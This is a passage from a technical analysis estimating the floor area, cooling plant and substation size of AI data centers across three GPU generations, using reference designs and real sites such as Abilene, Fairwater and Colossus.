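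Three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each fill 48 GB300 racks. At 142 kW per rack, the clusters draw about 6.8 MW and leave 0.7 MW for networking and storage. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #028*, from another equipment maker, divides power in similar proportions, with 32 GB300 racks of 142 kW and 32 supporting racks of 14 kW, for an average of 78 kW per rack. If Schneider Electric's hall also has one supporting rack for each GB300 rack, its 96 racks need about 480 square meters at the 5 square meters per rack of Reference Design 100. The density is then close to 16 kW per square meter. The same method gives about 15 kW per square meter for NVIDIA's GB200 design, where racks average 75 kW.

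The GB300 hall's 16 kW per square meter is only 40% more than the older liquid-cooled hall's 11.4 kW, although the AI racks draw almost twice as much power. The hall is also now a minor part of the facility. If the other space still came to 650 square meters per megawatt, the GB300 facility would cover about 5,400 square meters, and the hall would take up 9% of that. Doubling the hall's density again would then reduce the facility's floor area by less than 5%.

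Siemens has published an example for Vera Rubin with about 103 MW of IT power. Racks in a Vera Rubin cluster draw about 90 kW on average, including network and storage racks. At 5 square meters per rack, the Siemens example would need a hall of about 5,700 square meters, which works out to 18 kW per square meter. The floor area per rack is the weakest part of these estimates, because a large hall also needs main corridors and room to move equipment.

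### Floor area at real sites

Developers usually publish total floor area, which equals roof area only if the building has one story. Most also publish total power rather than IT power, so the IT figures below come mainly from Epoch AI.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is the simplest case. The first two buildings total 980,000 square feet, or about 45,500 square meters each, according to a press release from the developer, Crusoe, in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). Crusoe's total of about 4 million square feet for all eight buildings implies that the later ones are about as large. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts IT power at 103 MW per building, which matches Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings. Each building therefore has about 2.3 kW of IT power per square meter.

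Epoch AI assumes that the first building holds about 50,000 GPUs, or roughly 700 GB200 racks. If there are as many network and storage racks as GB200 racks, and every rack needs 5 square meters, the halls would take up about 7,000 square meters, or 15% of the building.

One Abilene building happens to have the same IT power as the Siemens example for Vera Rubin. Swapping GB200 racks for Vera Rubin racks in such a building would shrink the halls by about 1,300 square meters, or 3% of the floor area. The compute would rise from Epoch AI's estimate of 127,000 H100-equivalents to between 250,000 and 300,000.

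Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin is denser. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* quotes Microsoft as saying its three buildings have 1.2 million square feet "under roofs", or about 111,500 square meters. The phrase could mean roof area, but CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* calls it floor space and gives a capacity of 337.6 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 369 MW of IT power for what it calls Building 1. If all these figures describe the same first phase, the density is 3.0 to 3.3 kW per square meter.

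Microsoft's sister site near Atlanta seems similar. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports an area of more than 1 million square feet, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 321 MW of IT power for the first pair of buildings. That is about 3.5 kW per square meter if the area covers only that pair, and twice as much if it covers all four buildings now in operation.

Meta has put part of its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, in weatherproof tents. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the first four tents added 103 MW of IT power, or about 26 MW each. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* cites city permits for tents of about 125,000 square feet each, but the newsletter measuredai, in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, gives 1.3 million square feet for seven tents, or about 186,000 each. The density is therefore 2.2 kW of IT power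 per square meter using Cleanview's figure and 1.5 using measuredai's. Both are in the same general range as permanent buildings.

xAI's Colossus 1, in Memphis, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 139 MW of IT power for its first 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 340 MW today. The building's power density has therefore risen 2.4-fold under the same roof.

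An area for the factory alone is hard to find, but *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from measuredai, gives about 2.6 million square feet for xAI's three converted buildings. Epoch AI lists 946 MW for Colossus 2, the company's other Memphis data center. If those three buildings make up the two Colossus sites, their combined power averages 5.3 kW per square meter. This is the highest figure here and the least certain, because the area and the power come from different sources and dates.

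Racks in ordinary data centers still average about 11 kW, so Reference Designs 65 and 101 can represent a large data center from about 2020.

| Building | IT power | Floor area | Floor power density of the building | Floor area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Design 65 | 5.2 MW | 7,900 m² | 0.7 kW/m² | 1,520 m² |
| Reference Design 101 | 56 MW | 55,000 m² | 1.0 kW/m² | 980 m² |
| Abilene, one building | 103 MW | 45,500 m² | 2.3 kW/m² | 440 m² |
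| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | 338–369 MW | 111,500 m² | 3.0–3.3 kW/m² | 300–330 m² |
| Meta, one tent | 26 MW | 11,600–17,300 m² | 1.5–2.2 kW/m² | 450–670 m² |
| xAI, three buildings | 1,286 MW | 241,500 m² | 5.3 kW/m² | 190 m² |

A GB200 rack draws 13 to 22 times as much power as the racks in the two older designs, but the building at Abilene supports only 2.2 to 3.4 times as much power per square meter.

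The older designs may also include some outdoor space, which would make the real improvement even smaller. Reference Design 100 has 650 square meters per megawatt outside its halls, while an entire Abilene building, including its halls, needs only 440. A 3.8 MW facility probably uses space less efficiently than a 103 MW building, but Schneider Electric may well be counting the yard in this design too.

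Floor area can still reveal a bad power estimate. Epoch AI calculated 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin after mistaking its cooling units for another type, and rejected the result as unrealistic for a building of that size. Spread over the building's 111,500 square meters, 1.5 GW would be more than 13 kW per square meter. A liquid-cooled hall can reach that density, but a whole building, including its support space, must average far less.

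### Why buildings shrink less than racks

Support space and the less dense network and storage racks explain most of the difference in floor area between racks and buildings, but there are other reasons why buildings are larger than their racks require.

Weight can limit how closely dense racks are placed. A full GB200 rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes and stands on about 0.65 square meters, a load of about two tonnes per square meter. A concrete slab on the ground can usually carry this, but the raised floors and upper stories of older buildings often cannot, and the owner then has to reinforce them or leave more space between racks. Wider spacing gives up some of the floor area that the racks' density was supposed to save.

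Owners also leave spare room. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100s to 200,000 H100s and H200s between September 2024 and February 2025, while the outline of the building stayed the same. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and draws about the same power, so roughly half of the rack space must have been free at first.

Leaving floor space empty costs little compared with filling it. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power. The other $12 billion covers the facility, land and utility works, with much of it going to electrical and cooling equipment. Reducing the floor area by a tenth would barely change the total cost, but an owner who ran out of floor might have to wait a year or more for another building.

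The size of a reused building was set by its previous occupant. xAI used an Electrolux factory sized for assembling kitchen appliances because an existing building saved time. According to measuredai, xAI installed its first 100,000 GPUs there in 122 days. Meta chose tents for speed as well, and Cleanview reports that they cut construction time in half.

Roof size is therefore weak evidence of rack density. A large building with little power may have old, sparse racks, or new racks and a lot of empty floor.

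### Extra stories

A second story reduces roof area without any change in the racks or the chips. For floors of equal size:

**roof area = floor area / number of stories**

Microsoft built on two stories to shorten the cables between racks. *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that greater distance between racks delays the signals between them. With two stories, engineers can connect a rack to others directly above or below it as well as to its neighbors in the row.

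Only part of Fairwater Wisconsin has two stories. Lockwood, whose website documents large computing systems, describes a two-story building for the GPUs, a single-story building for storage and ordinary computing, and a separate cooling building. If the 111,500 square meters is floor area, the roofs must cover more than half of that, or at least 150 square meters per megawatt. If it is roof area, they cover about 300 square meters per megawatt. Abilene's roofs cover about 440 if its buildings have one story throughout. The second story could therefore explain much of Fairwater's smaller roof area per megawatt, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

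When halls are stacked, the upper floor has to carry heavy racks, and the building needs stronger columns, freight elevators and pipes between the stories. It also has less roof for each megawatt, so cooling equipment that might have gone on the roof may have to go on the ground. If it does, the developed area shrinks by less than the roof does.

### From building to site

At several large sites, the buildings would take up only a small part of the land even if all their floor area were on one level.

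| Site | Floor area | Land | Floor area as a share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | 111,500 m² | 127 ha | 9% |
| Microsoft, Rome, Georgia (planned) | 154,000 m² | 141 ha | 11% |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 344,000 m² | 283 ha | 12% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | over 93,000 m² | 34 ha | at least 27% |

The Rome figures come from an October 2026 filing described by the data center directory Baxtel, and the Shackelford County figures come from an Oracle fact sheet (2025). The Rome plan has 422 MW of capacity, or about 2.7 kW per square meter of building. If the 422 MW includes cooling and other overhead, and the peak PUE is 1.2, the density falls to 2.3 kW per square meter, the same as at Abilene.

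The formula for a building also works for a site, with the halls' share of the land in place of h. If buildings cover 11% of a site and halls take up 15% of the buildings, the halls occupy less than 2% of the land, and even removing them would shrink the site by no more than that.

A site's land area depends largely on how much land the owner could buy and what it plans to add. Fairwater Wisconsin has about 2.9 MW of IT power per hectare, while the first two buildings at Fairwater Atlanta have about 9 MW per hectare when their power is divided by the area of the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that both sites use the same generation of GPU, so the difference can't be used to infer how dense their racks are.

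### Floor area of the three builds

These figures support estimates of floor area for the running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The hall estimate allows 4 to 6 square meters per rack, including 18 kW network and storage racks. Schneider Electric's designs range from 3.7 to 5.0 square meters per rack, and the upper limit of 6 leaves some room for main corridors.

The real sites are a better guide to the floor area outside the hall than the small reference designs. On these assumptions, a GB200 hall needs about 70 square meters per megawatt. Subtracting this from the totals for Fairwater Wisconsin, Abilene and Meta's tents leaves roughly 250 to 600 square meters per megawatt for support space and spare room. The figure for xAI's buildings would lower the bottom of this range, but it is too uncertain to use.

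| Build | IT power | All racks | Hall area | Building floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 145 MW | about 4,100 | 16,000–25,000 m² | 53,000–112,000 m² |
| GB200 NVL72 | 83 MW | about 1,100 | 4,500–6,700 m² | 25,000–56,000 m² |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 34–41 MW | 390–430 | 1,500–2,600 m² | 10,000–27,000 m² |

The roof of a one-story building would cover about the area in the last column, or half that if the building had two full stories.

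Colossus 1 is a rough check on the DGX H100 build because it started with the same number of GPUs and nearly the same power. xAI's three buildings average about 80,000 square meters, near the middle of the estimated range, though the old factory that houses Colossus 1 may be larger or smaller than average. Abilene has about 36,000 square meters per 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with the GB200 estimate, but this isn't an independent check because the estimated range is partly based on Abilene.

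From the first build to the third, IT power falls by a factor of about four. The middle of the estimated range for the building's floor area falls only slightly more, by a factor of about four and a half, while the middle of the range for the hall falls by a factor of ten.

If the operator put the Vera Rubin chips in racks a fifth as dense, the cluster would have about 800 compute racks. Its hall would grow from about 2,000 to 5,200 square meters, and the building from about 18,000 to 21,000 square meters. The dense racks therefore make the hall about 60% smaller and the building about 15% smaller. More compute per watt accounts for nearly all the rest of the reduction since the DGX H100.

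The two newer builds would differ even less for a developer who trains entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, since they need about the same power for that work. The hall would be roughly a fifth smaller than for GB200, but the building would cover between 22,000 and 59,000 square meters, almost the same range.

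## The outdoor cooling plant, and what liquid cooling changes in it

A site with liquid cooling still has to get rid of the same number of megawatts of heat, but the heat arrives outside at a higher temperature. Hot water is easier to cool than lukewarm air, so the owner can choose from a wider range of outdoor machines, some of which take up much more ground than others.

### Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers

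A chiller works like a refrigerator. Water from the building warms a refrigerant, a fluid with a low boiling point, until the refrigerant evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The vapor then releases its heat in a condenser and turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the liquid's pressure, which cools it sharply, and the cycle starts again. An air-cooled chiller does this in one outdoor unit, with fans that draw air over the condenser. It can make water colder than the surrounding air. Trane's *Air-Cooled Magnetic Bearing Chiller* (2026) lists models that supply water at 16 to 29°C and run in air as hot as 54°C.

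The compressor's electricity becomes heat too. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-fan chiller that draws 500 kW to remove 2 MW of heat from the building's water on a 35°C day, so it releases 2.5 MW into the air. At that rate, chillers removing 100 MW of heat would draw 25 MW at that temperature.

From above, an air-cooled chiller is a long box with rows of fans on top. Trane's 24-fan model measures 15.8 by 2.2 meters and removes 1.4 to 2.1 MW of heat. The 36-fan model measures 17.1 by 3.0 meters and removes 2.3 to 3.0 MW. Across the range, the units occupy 17 to 26 square meters per megawatt of cooling.

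The yard has to be larger than that, because a chiller works less well if it draws in hot exhaust from the one next to it. Mitsubishi Electric's *Air‑Cooled Magnetic Bearing Chillers* lists room for wider gaps as one advantage of the company's shorter units. Chillers can also go on the roof, where they take up no ground. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a 48 MW building with rooftop chillers, owned by the data center landlord QTS.

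A dry cooler is simpler. Warm liquid flows through finned tubes, and fans blow outdoor air across them. It has no compressor, so it can't cool the liquid below the air temperature, and in practice the liquid stays a few degrees warmer. The largest model in Kelvion's *V-Shape Dry Cooler* (2025) has 22 fans, measures 13.2 by 2.5 meters and releases 2.14 MW of heat, or about 15 square meters per megawatt. But Kelvion rates it for liquid that cools from 40 to 35°C in 25°C air, and the same unit releases less heat on a hotter day.

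Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers both use fans a little under a meter across, so they look much alike from above. Writers also confuse them. SynMax, a data firm that tracks construction sites, quotes Crusoe as saying that Abilene releases its heat "via air-cooled chillers", and then calls the equipment dry coolers. Epoch AI identifies the 24-fan units there as chillers.

### Cooling towers and the Omaha site

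A cooling tower sprays warm water over a honeycomb material while a large fan pulls air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. From above, a tower looks like a square cell with one big round fan, or a row of such cells. In cool weather, it sometimes gives off a white plume.

Cooling towers are compact because moist air carries far more heat than dry air. A kilogram of dry air absorbs about 10 kilojoules as it warms from 25 to 35°C. Air that is saturated with water vapor at both temperatures absorbs about 53 kilojoules per kilogram of dry air, mostly in the extra vapor.

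At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, Epoch AI counts seven towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 meters across. Its model gives those 14 fans a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Under the industry's usual conversion, which assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower, that flow corresponds to 212 MW, almost the same as the modeled figure.

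That is a lot of cooling for one building, though, since Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 79 MW of IT power per building. Spare towers and heat from chiller compressors could each explain some of the gap, or the permit may cover two buildings. Dividing the flow among 28 fans gives 5,160 gallons per minute each. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that about 5,000 is common for a large cell, and that such a cell can cool 7 to 8 MW. The match with Epoch AI's model would then be a coincidence. Epoch AI warns that equipment specifications allow for capacities from half to twice what its model predicts.

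The towers are small in either case. If each fan stands on a cell ten meters square, 14 of them cover 1,400 square meters. Each megawatt of cooling needs about 7 square meters at 15 MW per fan, or about 14 at 7 MW per fan.

Many cooling towers serve water-cooled chillers, which stand indoors and can handle 15 to 20 MW each. An observer outside sees only the towers and can't tell whether they serve chillers. Google has said that its large Belgian campus has no chillers.

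The drawback of a compact tower is its water use. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a plant that released 100 MW entirely by evaporation would lose about 41 kilograms a second, or 3,600 cubic meters (nearly a million gallons) a day. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for conventional towers, which comes to 2,700 cubic meters a day for 100 MW. This lower figure is plausible as a yearly average, since the load is not always at its peak and some heat leaves as warm air. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite more than two liters per kilowatt-hour for large sites with water-cooled chillers, or over 4,800 cubic meters a day at full load. Operators must also regularly drain some of the water, because evaporation leaves salts behind.

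### How little area air cooling can need

A plant that uses no water has to put all its heat into dry air, which sets a minimum size for the openings that the air passes through:

**area = heat / (air density × specific heat × temperature rise × air speed)**

With the same density and specific heat of air as for the racks, 100 MW of heat gives the following areas.

| Temperature rise of the air | Area at 5 m per second | Area at 10 m per second |
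|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 1,660 m² | 830 m² |
| 15°C | 1,110 m² | 550 m² |
| 20°C | 830 m² | 410 m² |

The choice of racks or chips changes these numbers only if it changes the 100 MW. Otherwise, an engineer can only make the air hotter or move it faster. In a dry cooler, the air cannot leave hotter than the incoming liquid, so on a 35°C day with liquid at 50°C, the air can warm by at most 15°C. Moving the air faster takes more fan power, about four times as much to push the same amount of air through half the opening.

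Kelvion's largest dry cooler is close to the limit. Under the rated conditions, its air can warm by at most 15°C, so removing 2.14 MW of heat requires at least 118 cubic meters of air per second. Even with 22 fans of the widest size Kelvion offers, the air must move through them at more than 7 meters per second. The fan openings make up about half of the unit's footprint, and the rest is frame and gaps. A real plant therefore needs about twice the area in the table, plus any space between the units.

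Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin provides a check at full scale. Microsoft says 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool the water in "fins" on either side of the data center. The fans' openings have a total area of about 5,000 square meters. If the site's IT power is 369 MW, as Epoch AI estimates, and the air carrying away that heat warms by 12°C, the air has to move through the fans at about 5 meters per second, which is a reasonable speed.

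Fairwater's fans are slightly wider than Omaha's but handle far less heat because Fairwater's cooling system doesn't evaporate water. Each fan accounts for about 2 MW, compared with 7 to 15 MW at Omaha. This is why Epoch AI estimated 1.5 GW for the site when it mistook the fans for cooling towers.

The site uses refrigeration. Microsoft mentions an enormous water-cooled chiller plant, while Lockwood describes the fins as dry coolers. Both can be right if the chillers are indoors and pass their heat to water that the outdoor fans cool. Trane (2026) describes this layout, with dry coolers replacing the open tower a chiller would normally use. A plant without plumes may therefore still have chillers.

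### What a higher supply temperature does

Supply temperature, the temperature of the liquid as it enters the racks, largely determines whether dry coolers are enough on their own. The building's water has to be cooler than this liquid because the CDU needs a temperature difference to move heat between the loops. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the usual difference in a plate heat exchanger at 2 to 3°C. With a 45°C supply, the water would have to reach the CDU at about 42°C and would return to the dry coolers at about 52°C.

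A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the gap between the liquid's average temperature and the air temperature. In Kelvion's rating, that gap is 12.5°C. Scaling from this rating gives the area of dry coolers needed per megawatt in different weather, assuming the water warms by 10°C in the building.

| Outdoor air | 35°C supply | 45°C supply |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 16 m² | 9 m² |
| 30°C | 28 m² | 11 m² |
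| 35°C | not possible | 16 m² |
| 40°C | not possible | 28 m² |
| 42°C or more | not possible | not possible |

This rule agrees well with a more detailed calculation in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026), which used software to size dry coolers for a 10 MW data center in El Paso, Texas, that needs water at 41.7°C. The data center needed eight units when the air was 5.3°C cooler than the water and 11 when it was only 2.8°C cooler, an increase of 38%, compared with the 39% that the rule predicts.

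So raising the supply temperature by ten degrees lets dry coolers work on days that are ten degrees hotter, or allows much smaller coolers on the same day. But the benefit depends on a CDU that keeps the gap between its incoming water and the rack supply small. The overview of Schneider Electric's Reference Design 100, *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters*, has water reaching the CDUs at 31°C to supply the racks at 40°C. With the same 9°C gap, a 45°C supply would need water at 36°C, which dry coolers could not provide on an ordinary summer afternoon in Texas.

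### NVIDIA's claims and the engineers' doubts

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the coming Vera Rubin systems, "No water chillers are necessary." According to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026), shares of some chiller makers fell as much as 10% within hours.

NVIDIA's later statements are more careful. It says its 45°C design can cut water use for cooling to near zero in favorable climates. Its head of data center cooling, Ali Heydari, allows for chillers during "maybe 1% of the year", or about 88 hours, in some climates. NVIDIA also concedes that conditions in Phoenix, Arizona, are very different from those in the Scottish Highlands. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, likewise says that warm-water cooling without chillers brings water use close to zero in many climates.

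Cooling with hot water is not new. TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* reports that IBM cooled a supercomputer in Zurich with 60°C liquid 16 years earlier. It also notes that NVIDIA's design is a set of recommendations, so the design is little evidence of what companies have built. The move to 45°C is also not a large step from the previous generation. In *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*, Haddon (2026) quotes the head of the cooling company LiquidStack as saying that NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, which include GB200, already accepted up to 40°C. Another supplier, DCX, told Haddon that it had built GB200 installations designed for 44°C.

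Most of the doubts in Haddon's article are about what operators will choose to do. Eric Williams of Compass Datacenters says large customers often run their equipment cooler than the temperature limit, for consistent performance and lower risk. A data center also holds storage and networking equipment, and perhaps chips from other makers, with lower ones. Compass now designs for 80% liquid and 20% air cooling. If a fifth of the heat still leaves through room air at 25 or 30°C, the site needs chilled water for that part on any hot day.

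Climate is the other objection. ASHRAE publishes the temperature that each city exceeds for 0.4% of the year, or about 35 hours. Mokkapati and Das cite 44.0°C for Phoenix, 42.9°C for Las Vegas and 41.1°C for Tucson. All three are too hot for dry coolers that have to deliver water at 41.7°C with a margin of 1.1°C above the air temperature. They suggest that Phoenix would probably become feasible with water at 45°C, but it narrowly fails because adding their margin to 44.0°C gives 45.1°C. The 45°C also refers to water leaving the dry cooler, and that water would have to be cooler if the racks need 45°C.

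Phoenix exceeds 41.7°C for 2% of the year. With building water at 42°C and the same small margin, its dry coolers would not be enough on their own for at least 175 hours a year. That fits Steve Solomon's assessment in Axios' *Nvidia says AI's water challenge is largely solved* (2026). Solomon, who runs data center engineering at Microsoft, says operators could do without mechanical chillers in most climates most of the time, even in Arizona, if all chips tolerated such warm liquid.

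Vertiv's *Beyond the compressor-less hype* is far more pessimistic. It puts the design temperature at 40°C or more in over 90% of North America's top data center markets. That figure looks high, because only Phoenix, Las Vegas and Tucson reach 40°C by ASHRAE's 0.4% measure among the 12 western cities that Mokkapati and Das examined, and those 12 include some of the hottest data center locations in the country. Vertiv may be designing for rarer extremes, or for the hot air that collects around the equipment. Vertiv also sells chillers, Mokkapati's employer sells coolers that spray water, and NVIDIA has an interest in making its racks sound easy to cool.

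Whether the owner had to install chillers matters more to an observer than how many hours they run, because a chiller that runs for 88 hours a year still stands in the yard all year.

The chiller plant need not be full-size. On a 44°C afternoon in Phoenix, dry coolers could still cool the returning water from 52 to about 47°C, half the required cooling, and chillers would bring it down to 42°C. Vertiv describes a "trim cooler" that does both in one unit, with compressors that switch on only in hot weather.

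Water can also add cooling capacity during the hottest hours. In an adiabatic cooler, a spray or a wet pad cools the incoming air before it reaches the tubes. Güntner's *Super Vario* claims that wet pads raise a unit's capacity by up to 260%. Kelvion (2023) offers a hybrid wet and dry model 11.5 meters long and 2.7 meters wide, the longest in a range that goes up to 3.4 MW. If this model reaches that capacity, it needs only about 9 square meters per megawatt. Schneider Electric chose adiabatic coolers for its GB300 design. They look much like dry coolers from above. An owner in a hot city can use them to keep the plant small while still running it dry for most of the year.

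### A smaller plant or a different one

The estimates so far give the following areas for the machines alone, without the space between them.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Area per MW of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long boxes with many small fans | 17–26 m² |
| Dry cooler, 45°C supply, 35–40°C air | Long boxes with many small fans | 16–28 m² |
| Cooling tower | Few large fans, sometimes a plume | 7–14 m² |

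A plant that uses dry coolers instead of air-cooled chillers is about the same size and looks almost the same. Replacing cooling towers with dry coolers removes the plumes but roughly doubles the plant's area, and can more than double it in hot climates. A Phoenix site with dry coolers and half a set of chillers would need more ground than one with chillers alone.

In mild climates, warmer water shrinks the plant. At 30°C outdoors, a 45°C supply needs only 11 square meters of dry coolers per megawatt. DCX's technology chief, Maciek Szadkowski, told Haddon that a supply 10°C warmer could cut spending on heat-rejection equipment by a third in places like northern Virginia. That spending includes metal and construction materials, so the ground area may not fall by the same proportion.

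So far, the liquid-cooled sites in the United States have mostly kept refrigeration. Abilene has air-cooled chillers and Fairwater Wisconsin has water-cooled ones, though both hold GB200 racks. Reference Design 100 uses chillers even for its liquid loop, but they can switch off their compressors in cold weather. Axios expects that fully warm-water systems will take years to spread.

Switching to liquid cooling can add an outdoor plant to a site that had none. Many large air-cooled data centers blow outdoor air through the halls. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a 48 MW Microsoft design that does this, with a water spray for hot days, and an Amazon building in Virginia with 50 MW of IT power and no apparent outdoor cooling units. The airflow formula still applies to such buildings, but the openings are louvers in the walls and exhausts on the roof. Epoch AI says that a standard Amazon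 building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and expects the design to become less workable as racks get denser. An owner who switches from this design to direct-to-chip cooling will need chillers, towers or dry coolers outside, which are easier to recognize than louvers.

Some ordinary data centers reject heat to rivers, seawater or district heating instead, such as a Google site in Finland that uses seawater.

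### Cooling plants for the three builds

The 83 MW of IT power in the running example's GB200 build agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for real sites, which work out to 81 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene and 83 MW at Fairwater Atlanta. However, Epoch AI uses the same allowance for networking and storage as the example does.

The table is based on a cooling capacity of 1.2 times IT power, which allows for other heat in the building and for spare units. Reference Design 100 has 1.3 to 1.4 times, but a small facility needs proportionally more spares. The table is also based on a guess that the gaps and pipes between the machines take up as much ground as the machines.

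| Build | Cooling capacity | Air-cooled chillers | Cooling towers | Dry coolers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 174 MW | 5,900–9,000 m² | 2,400–4,900 m² | not in hot weather |
| GB200 NVL72 | 100 MW | 3,400–5,200 m² | 1,400–2,800 m² | 3,200–5,500 m² |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 41–49 MW | 1,400–2,600 m² | 600–1,400 m² | 1,300–2,700 m² |

DGX H100 servers accept air at no more than 30°C, so dry coolers alone cannot serve them through a warm summer. xAI cooled its H100 cluster in Memphis with both open towers and air-cooled chillers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The dry cooler figures for GB200 are based on a 40°C supply and outdoor air at 30 to 35°C, and those for Vera Rubin on a 45°C supply and outdoor air at 35 to 40°C. Both columns are calculated as if all the heat left through warm liquid, so a real site would probably also have a few chillers for its air-cooled racks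 and, with GB200, for the heat that leaves the trays as warm air.

Fairwater Wisconsin suggests that the estimates are about the right size. If each of its 172 fans stands over a square 7 to 10 meters wide, the fins cover 8,400 to 17,200 square meters, or 23 to 47 square meters per megawatt of IT power, compared with 38 to 66 for the dry coolers in the table. heise online reports that Fairwater's cooling systems take up almost as much space as the hardware. For the builds in the table, the plant's area is only around a tenth of the building's floor area, perhaps because Fairwater's plant is being compared with a compact two-story building that holds only the GPUs.

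If both builds use chillers, the Vera Rubin build needs a cooling plant about a quarter the size of the DGX H100 build's, and its IT power is smaller by the same factor. Denser racks don't contribute to this reduction, because the yard would hold the same number of cooling machines if the operator spread the Vera Rubin chips over more racks and cooled them with liquid at the same temperature.

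## Substations, generators and on-site power

A substation has to carry the power of the whole site, so its size depends on megawatts, just as the size of the cooling plant does. A short formula gives the transformer capacity that a site needs:

**transformer capacity = IT power × peak PUE / power factor**

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), or millions of volts times amperes. Power factor is the fraction of that product that delivers energy. The transformer must also carry current that flows back and forth between the grid and the site's equipment without doing work. Virginia Electric and Power Company (2025) notes in an application for new power lines that megawatts and MVA are nearly interchangeable when the power factor is close to one. The calculations here assume a power factor of 0.95.

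The site also needs spare capacity, because customers could face a long outage if a substation transformer failed. The Virginia utility keeps a plan for moving the load to other equipment if it loses any one transformer. The table applies the formula to the running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents, with a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. It uses 112 MVA transformers, the size the utility has chosen for four new substations near Culpeper, Virginia, and adds one spare.

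| Build | IT power | Site power | Transformer capacity needed | 112 MVA transformers, with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 145 MW | 174–203 MW | 183–214 MVA | 3 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 83 MW | 100–116 MW | 105–122 MVA | 2–3 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 34–41 MW | 41–57 MW | 43–60 MVA | 2 |

Rack density doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on these numbers.

The capacity needed falls by a factor of about four from the first build to the third, but the number of transformers only falls from three to two, because the third build still needs one transformer and a spare. A utility could choose smaller units, say two of 60 MVA. The installed capacity would then fall from 336 to 120 MVA, still less than a factor of three, because one spare is a larger share of a small substation.

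### Efficient chips and efficient cooling

The substation for a given amount of compute can shrink because the chips do more work per watt or because the site uses less power for cooling. The first effect is much larger. At a peak PUE of 1.4, moving from the DGX H100 build to the Vera Rubin build cuts site power from 203 MW to between 48 and 57 MW, a saving of about 150 MW. Lowering the Vera Rubin build's peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 saves another 7 or 8 MW, or 14% of the remaining power, and eliminating the overhead entirely would save only 29%.

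Chillers account for much of the overhead on a hot day, when they draw power equal to about a quarter of the heat load. A site that needs only dry coolers avoids most of that extra demand, but the owner can order a smaller grid connection only if the site can run without chillers on the hottest afternoon.

Designers of recent facilities don't yet count on the saving. *Siemens and Partners Develop Reference Architecture Purpose-Built for NVIDIA AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a Vera Rubin facility with 136 MW of total capacity for 100 MW of IT load, a ratio of 1.36. For Abilene, which has air-cooled chillers, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, so the ratio is 1.43.

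Liquid cooling also reduces server fan power. This power counts as IT power, so the saving lowers the rack's power and can even raise the PUE slightly.

### How much land a substation takes

The Culpeper application gives the area and planned load of the four substations, which will serve three data center campuses. It lists a combined load for the McDevitt and Chandler substations because they serve the same customer.

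| Substation | Planned load | Area | Area per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Pony | 259 MW | 2.0 ha (5.0 acres) | 0.78 ha |
| McDevitt and Chandler | 545 MW | 3.7 ha (9.2 acres) | 0.68 ha |
| Palomino | 295 MW | 1.8 ha (4.4 acres) | 0.60 ha |
| All four | 1,099 MW | 7.5 ha (18.6 acres) | 0.69 ha |

The substation with the smallest load covers the most land, and the one with the largest load covers the least. Mt. Pony has four circuit breakers, while the others have six. The shape of the plot and the utility's standard layout probably affect a substation's area more than a 36 MW difference in load does. Another Virginia substation, Takeoff, has five transformers totaling 504 MVA on just 1.7 hectares, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024).

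The number of substations can be more informative than their area. The Virginia utility limits the load on any one substation to 300 MW, so that a single failure can't cut off more than that. A gigawatt of data centers in its territory therefore needs at least four substations.

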